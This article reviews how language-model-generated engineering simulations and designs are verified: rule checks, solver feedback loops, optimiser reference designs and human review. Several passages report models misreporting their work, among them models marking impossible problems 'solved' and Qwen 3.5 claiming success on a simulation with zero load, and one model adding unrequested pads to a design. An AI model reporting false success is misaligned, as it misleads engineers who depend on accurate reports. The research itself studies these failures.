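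GPT-6.1-Sol's six wrong set-ups also passed every rule. One added unrequested solid pads around the supports. Three used about 3–10% more material than intended and came out 0.7–2.5% stiffer, so a reader who looked only at the stiffness would take them for improvements. A rule needs a list of what the problem allows, like the fixed anchor points in PolyBridgeBench, to catch an added pad or support.

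A rule also has to stop the calculation when a value violates it. *A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS* (2026) describes a system that warns the user about a Poisson's ratio above 0.49 but still runs the simulation. Poisson's ratio measures how much a material narrows when stretched, and ordinary finite elements become unreliable as it approaches 0.5.

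### Wrong problems that a solver accepts

A solver is the best check for an under-sized design, but it takes the problem it receives as correct, including any invented support.

Yang and Wang switched off their rules and ran three set-ups that should have been rejected. Two failed in the solver. In the third, the load acted on a region that had to stay empty. The solver gives empty cells a tiny stiffness to keep the equations solvable, so it found a solution, which passed all the numerical checks. The structure was about 380 million times as flexible as the corrected one. The rule against loads in empty regions catches this case in milliseconds.

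Engineers often test a simulation by repeating it with smaller cells to see whether the result settles. This shows whether the cells are small enough, but the result can also settle when the simulation is solving the wrong problem. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (2026) reports on five plausible bugs planted in a correct solver, including a boundary left electrically insulated instead of grounded. The results settled in all five cases, but a separate mathematical check of the output caught every bug.

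Such errors are common when models write the solver's input. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, gave 220 problems to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. When the models could use only the program's error messages to repair their files, 39–40% of all cases ended with a file that ran but contained the wrong physics. Comparing the equations in each file with the intended ones, and reporting the differences to the model, reduced that share to 28–31%. The intended equations came from the model's own reading of the request, so this comparison can't catch a misreading.

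### Returning each violation with its size

Luo and colleagues ran the most complete test of solver feedback in structural design. They used 44 problems: 12 simple beams (supported at each end), 8 cantilevers (fixed at one end), 9 continuous beams (over several supports), 6 trusses and 9 frames. DeepSeek V4 generated the designs, and a finite-element program checked them.

The checking has three layers. The first tests the finite-element program itself on ten standard cases, with an allowed error of 1–3%. The second checks for missing parts in the model of the structure and shows the user a drawing to confirm. Its automatic test for supports is weak because it requires only one fixed direction of movement, but a flat structure needs at least three to stay in place. The third compares the results with limits from Chinese building codes. For example, a simple beam may sag by at most 1/250 of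 its span, or 24 mm for a 6 m beam.

When a design breaks a limit, the system reports to the model which limit it broke and by how much. In one example, it reports that the sag is 21% too large, with an instruction to make the section deeper or choose a higher grade of material. The model revises the design and the solver checks it again, for up to ten rounds.

Reporting the size of the violation helps the model avoid overcorrecting. The sag of a solid rectangular beam is inversely proportional to the cube of its depth, so correcting a sag 21% over the limit takes only about 7% more depth (1.07³ ≈ 1.23). A model given only a pass/fail result might double the depth. The advice about material is less useful for steel, since higher grades are stronger but hardly any stiffer.

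Once a design meets the code, the economy step scores it for safety, economy, structural efficiency and sustainability. If the total score, the safety score or the economy score is too low, the model proposes three variants that change the weakest aspect by 10–30%. The solver checks each variant, and the system keeps the one with the highest total. When the safety score is low, the model may not shrink the section to save material.

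Luo and colleagues ran each problem ten times with and without these two steps.

| Result over 440 runs | Without the loop | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Designs that met the code | 56.8% | 98.6% |
| Mean material volume | 1.423 m³ | 1.341 m³ |
| Mean minimum safety factor | 10.4 | 6.7 |

The improvement came from the feedback loop. A single prompt, one agent with tools, and a team of five agents without the loop all reached 56.8%. In a smaller test on nine problems, removing only the repair step reduced compliance from 100% to 71.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also reached 100% with the full system, but on only five problems.

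The loop takes two to three times as much computation as a single pass. A complete design still took only about two minutes on average, and its model calls cost about 0.05 yuan, less than one US cent.

### Over-built beams and failed frames

The averages combine two very different groups. Without the loop, every simple beam and cantilever met the code, while every truss and frame failed.

| Structure | Problems | Labelled under-sized at the start | Failed without the loop | Met the code with the loop |
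|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple beam | 12 | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Cantilever | 8 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Continuous beam | 9 | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| Truss | 6 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Frame | 9 | 9 | 9 | 93.3% |
| Total | 44 | 23 | 19 | 98.6% |

Luo and colleagues describe 23 problems as starting with under-sized sections, but only 19 designs failed without the loop. Eight simple beams labelled under-sized passed, and four continuous beams labelled compliant failed, which gives 23 − 8 + 4 = 19. The paper doesn't explain how the starting sections were set, so the labels may have been predictions that no one compared with the results.

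The mismatch affects how much credit each step gets. Luo and colleagues report that the repair step added 8.2 points to the quality score in the 23 "under-sized" problems and 1.1 points in the other 21. But a repair step can't do much for a design that already passes. If the whole gain across all 44 problems came from the 19 failures, it would average about 11 points per failure.

The mean safety factor of 10.4 is misleading for the same reason. If the minimum covers every code check, a failed design has a factor below 1, so the 25 designs that passed must have averaged at least 17 for the overall mean to reach 10.4. With the loop, the same 25 could have averaged at most about 11. They lost a lot of their margin, but many were probably still far heavier than necessary.

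The 5.8% saving in material also combines the two groups. Repairing an under-sized truss usually adds material, so the designs that already passed probably lost more than 5.8% of theirs. Without a reference design for each problem, nobody can tell how much surplus material remained.

Six of the 440 runs with the loop still failed, all on frames with a faulty layout, which resizing can't repair. The system marked them as failures and listed the broken limits, which is more useful than the "solved" status that some models gave to impossible problems.

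### A reference design from an optimiser

A cost comparison takes seconds once a reference exists. A checker can find the lightest beam in a table of 21 sections by trying them all. A robot made of catalogue parts may have billions of possible combinations, so finding the cheapest takes an optimiser.

In *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design*, Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp (2026) first asked GPT-5.5 to directly choose the parts for a small quadcopter and a line-following robot. They could not verify any of its 30 designs as feasible. Of these, 23 broke at least one requirement, and the other seven couldn't be fully checked because the catalogue lacked a necessary value, often a motor's continuous power.

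They then had GPT-5.5 write the equations, compatibility rules and goals for the robot instead. A person reviewed and corrected this engineering model, and an optimiser searched the catalogue for the best designs that satisfied it. The final version had 34 constraints for the quadcopter and 61 for the line-following robot.

One quadcopter constraint requires at least 600 seconds of flight, calculated as

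flight time = 0.8 × battery energy ÷ (hover power + 5 W).

The 0.8 is the assumed usable fraction of the battery's listed energy. With a 24.4 watt-hour battery and a hover power of 120 W, the flight time is about 560 seconds, so the design fails. If all the energy were usable, the time would be about 700 seconds and the design would pass. A direct answer could hide this assumption, but here an engineer can see it and replace it with a measurement.

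The optimiser guarantees that a design is feasible and optimal only under the equations it receives. An expert wrote an engineering model for the line-following robot without seeing GPT-5.5's. Only 7 of the 34 best designs from GPT-5.5's model satisfied the expert's constraints, and 29 of the 69 best designs from the expert's model satisfied GPT-5.5's. Battery life was the biggest source of disagreement.

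This also makes the result of 0 out of 30 less damning. The researchers judged GPT-5.5's direct designs by constraints it had not seen, and about half of the expert's best designs broke those constraints too. Still, 14 of GPT-5.5's 15 direct designs for the line-following robot broke them, a much higher share.

### Fifteen simulations of a stent

When each simulation takes hours, the solver can take far longer than the language model. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra up to 15 simulations to improve a magnesium stent, a small tubular scaffold that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. The goal was to reduce the strain in the stent's bends, where damage usually begins. The new stent could not use more metal than the original. Within small tolerances, it also had to be at least as wide inside and shorten no more as it expanded.

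The model could change about 1,650 dimensions. Before running a simulation, it could use a check that built the geometry and reported any broken rules without using up a simulation. Its best design reduced the strain measure by 32%, from 0.1604 to 0.1085. Tosca, an industrial shape optimiser, reduced it by 10% from the same starting design with the same budget. The improved stent used almost exactly as much metal as the limit allowed, so the gain came from putting the metal in better places.

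The model calls cost US$19.44. Each simulation took about two hours, and the whole run took 35 hours. For an earlier design by the same model, the researchers also ran a more realistic simulation that included squeezing the stent onto its balloon and the damage this causes. That simulation took 39 hours, compared with 17 for the original stent. The design's strain advantage shrank from 25% to 14%, though its worst spot had 63% less damage. The design also needed about 16% more force to squeeze onto the balloon, which the simpler simulation could not show because it left out that step.

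The limits have to be chosen carefully. In early trials, two proposals made the stent longer, which lowers the percentage by which it shortens without improving the design. Starostina and colleagues therefore set the limit in millimetres.

A person wrote the simulation set-up for the stent. In a separate test, six models had to write their own set-up for a stretched bar. Qwen 3.5 produced a valid study in one of nine sessions. In three others, it reported success after accepting a simulation that ran but measured the wrong thing, such as one with a pulling force of zero. The other five models produced a valid study in 10 of 11 sessions.

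### What an engineer adds

An engineer can check whether the solver has been given the right problem, and can change a layout that resizing can't fix. Luo and colleagues' system includes a drawing so that the user can spot a misread span or a load pointing the wrong way. In the experiments, however, a script gave default answers in place of the user's, so the results don't show how many misreadings people would catch.

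Human checkers also disagree with each other. Yang and Wang each judged 41 disputed set-ups against the briefs and reached the same verdict on 33. Some of the engineering students also rejected correct solutions from GPT-5.1.

The time an engineer spends checking is easy to underestimate. Luo and colleagues put a complete design at 5–12 minutes, including the user's part, compared with about two hours by hand. Yang and Wang estimate that a user who pastes an existing brief into their system needs about 25 seconds of typing, clicking and thinking, compared with 104 seconds to enter the problem through the graphical interface. But the 25 seconds don't include the time an engineer needs to compare the finished set-up with the brief, and no automatic check in their system caught the six wrong set-ups.
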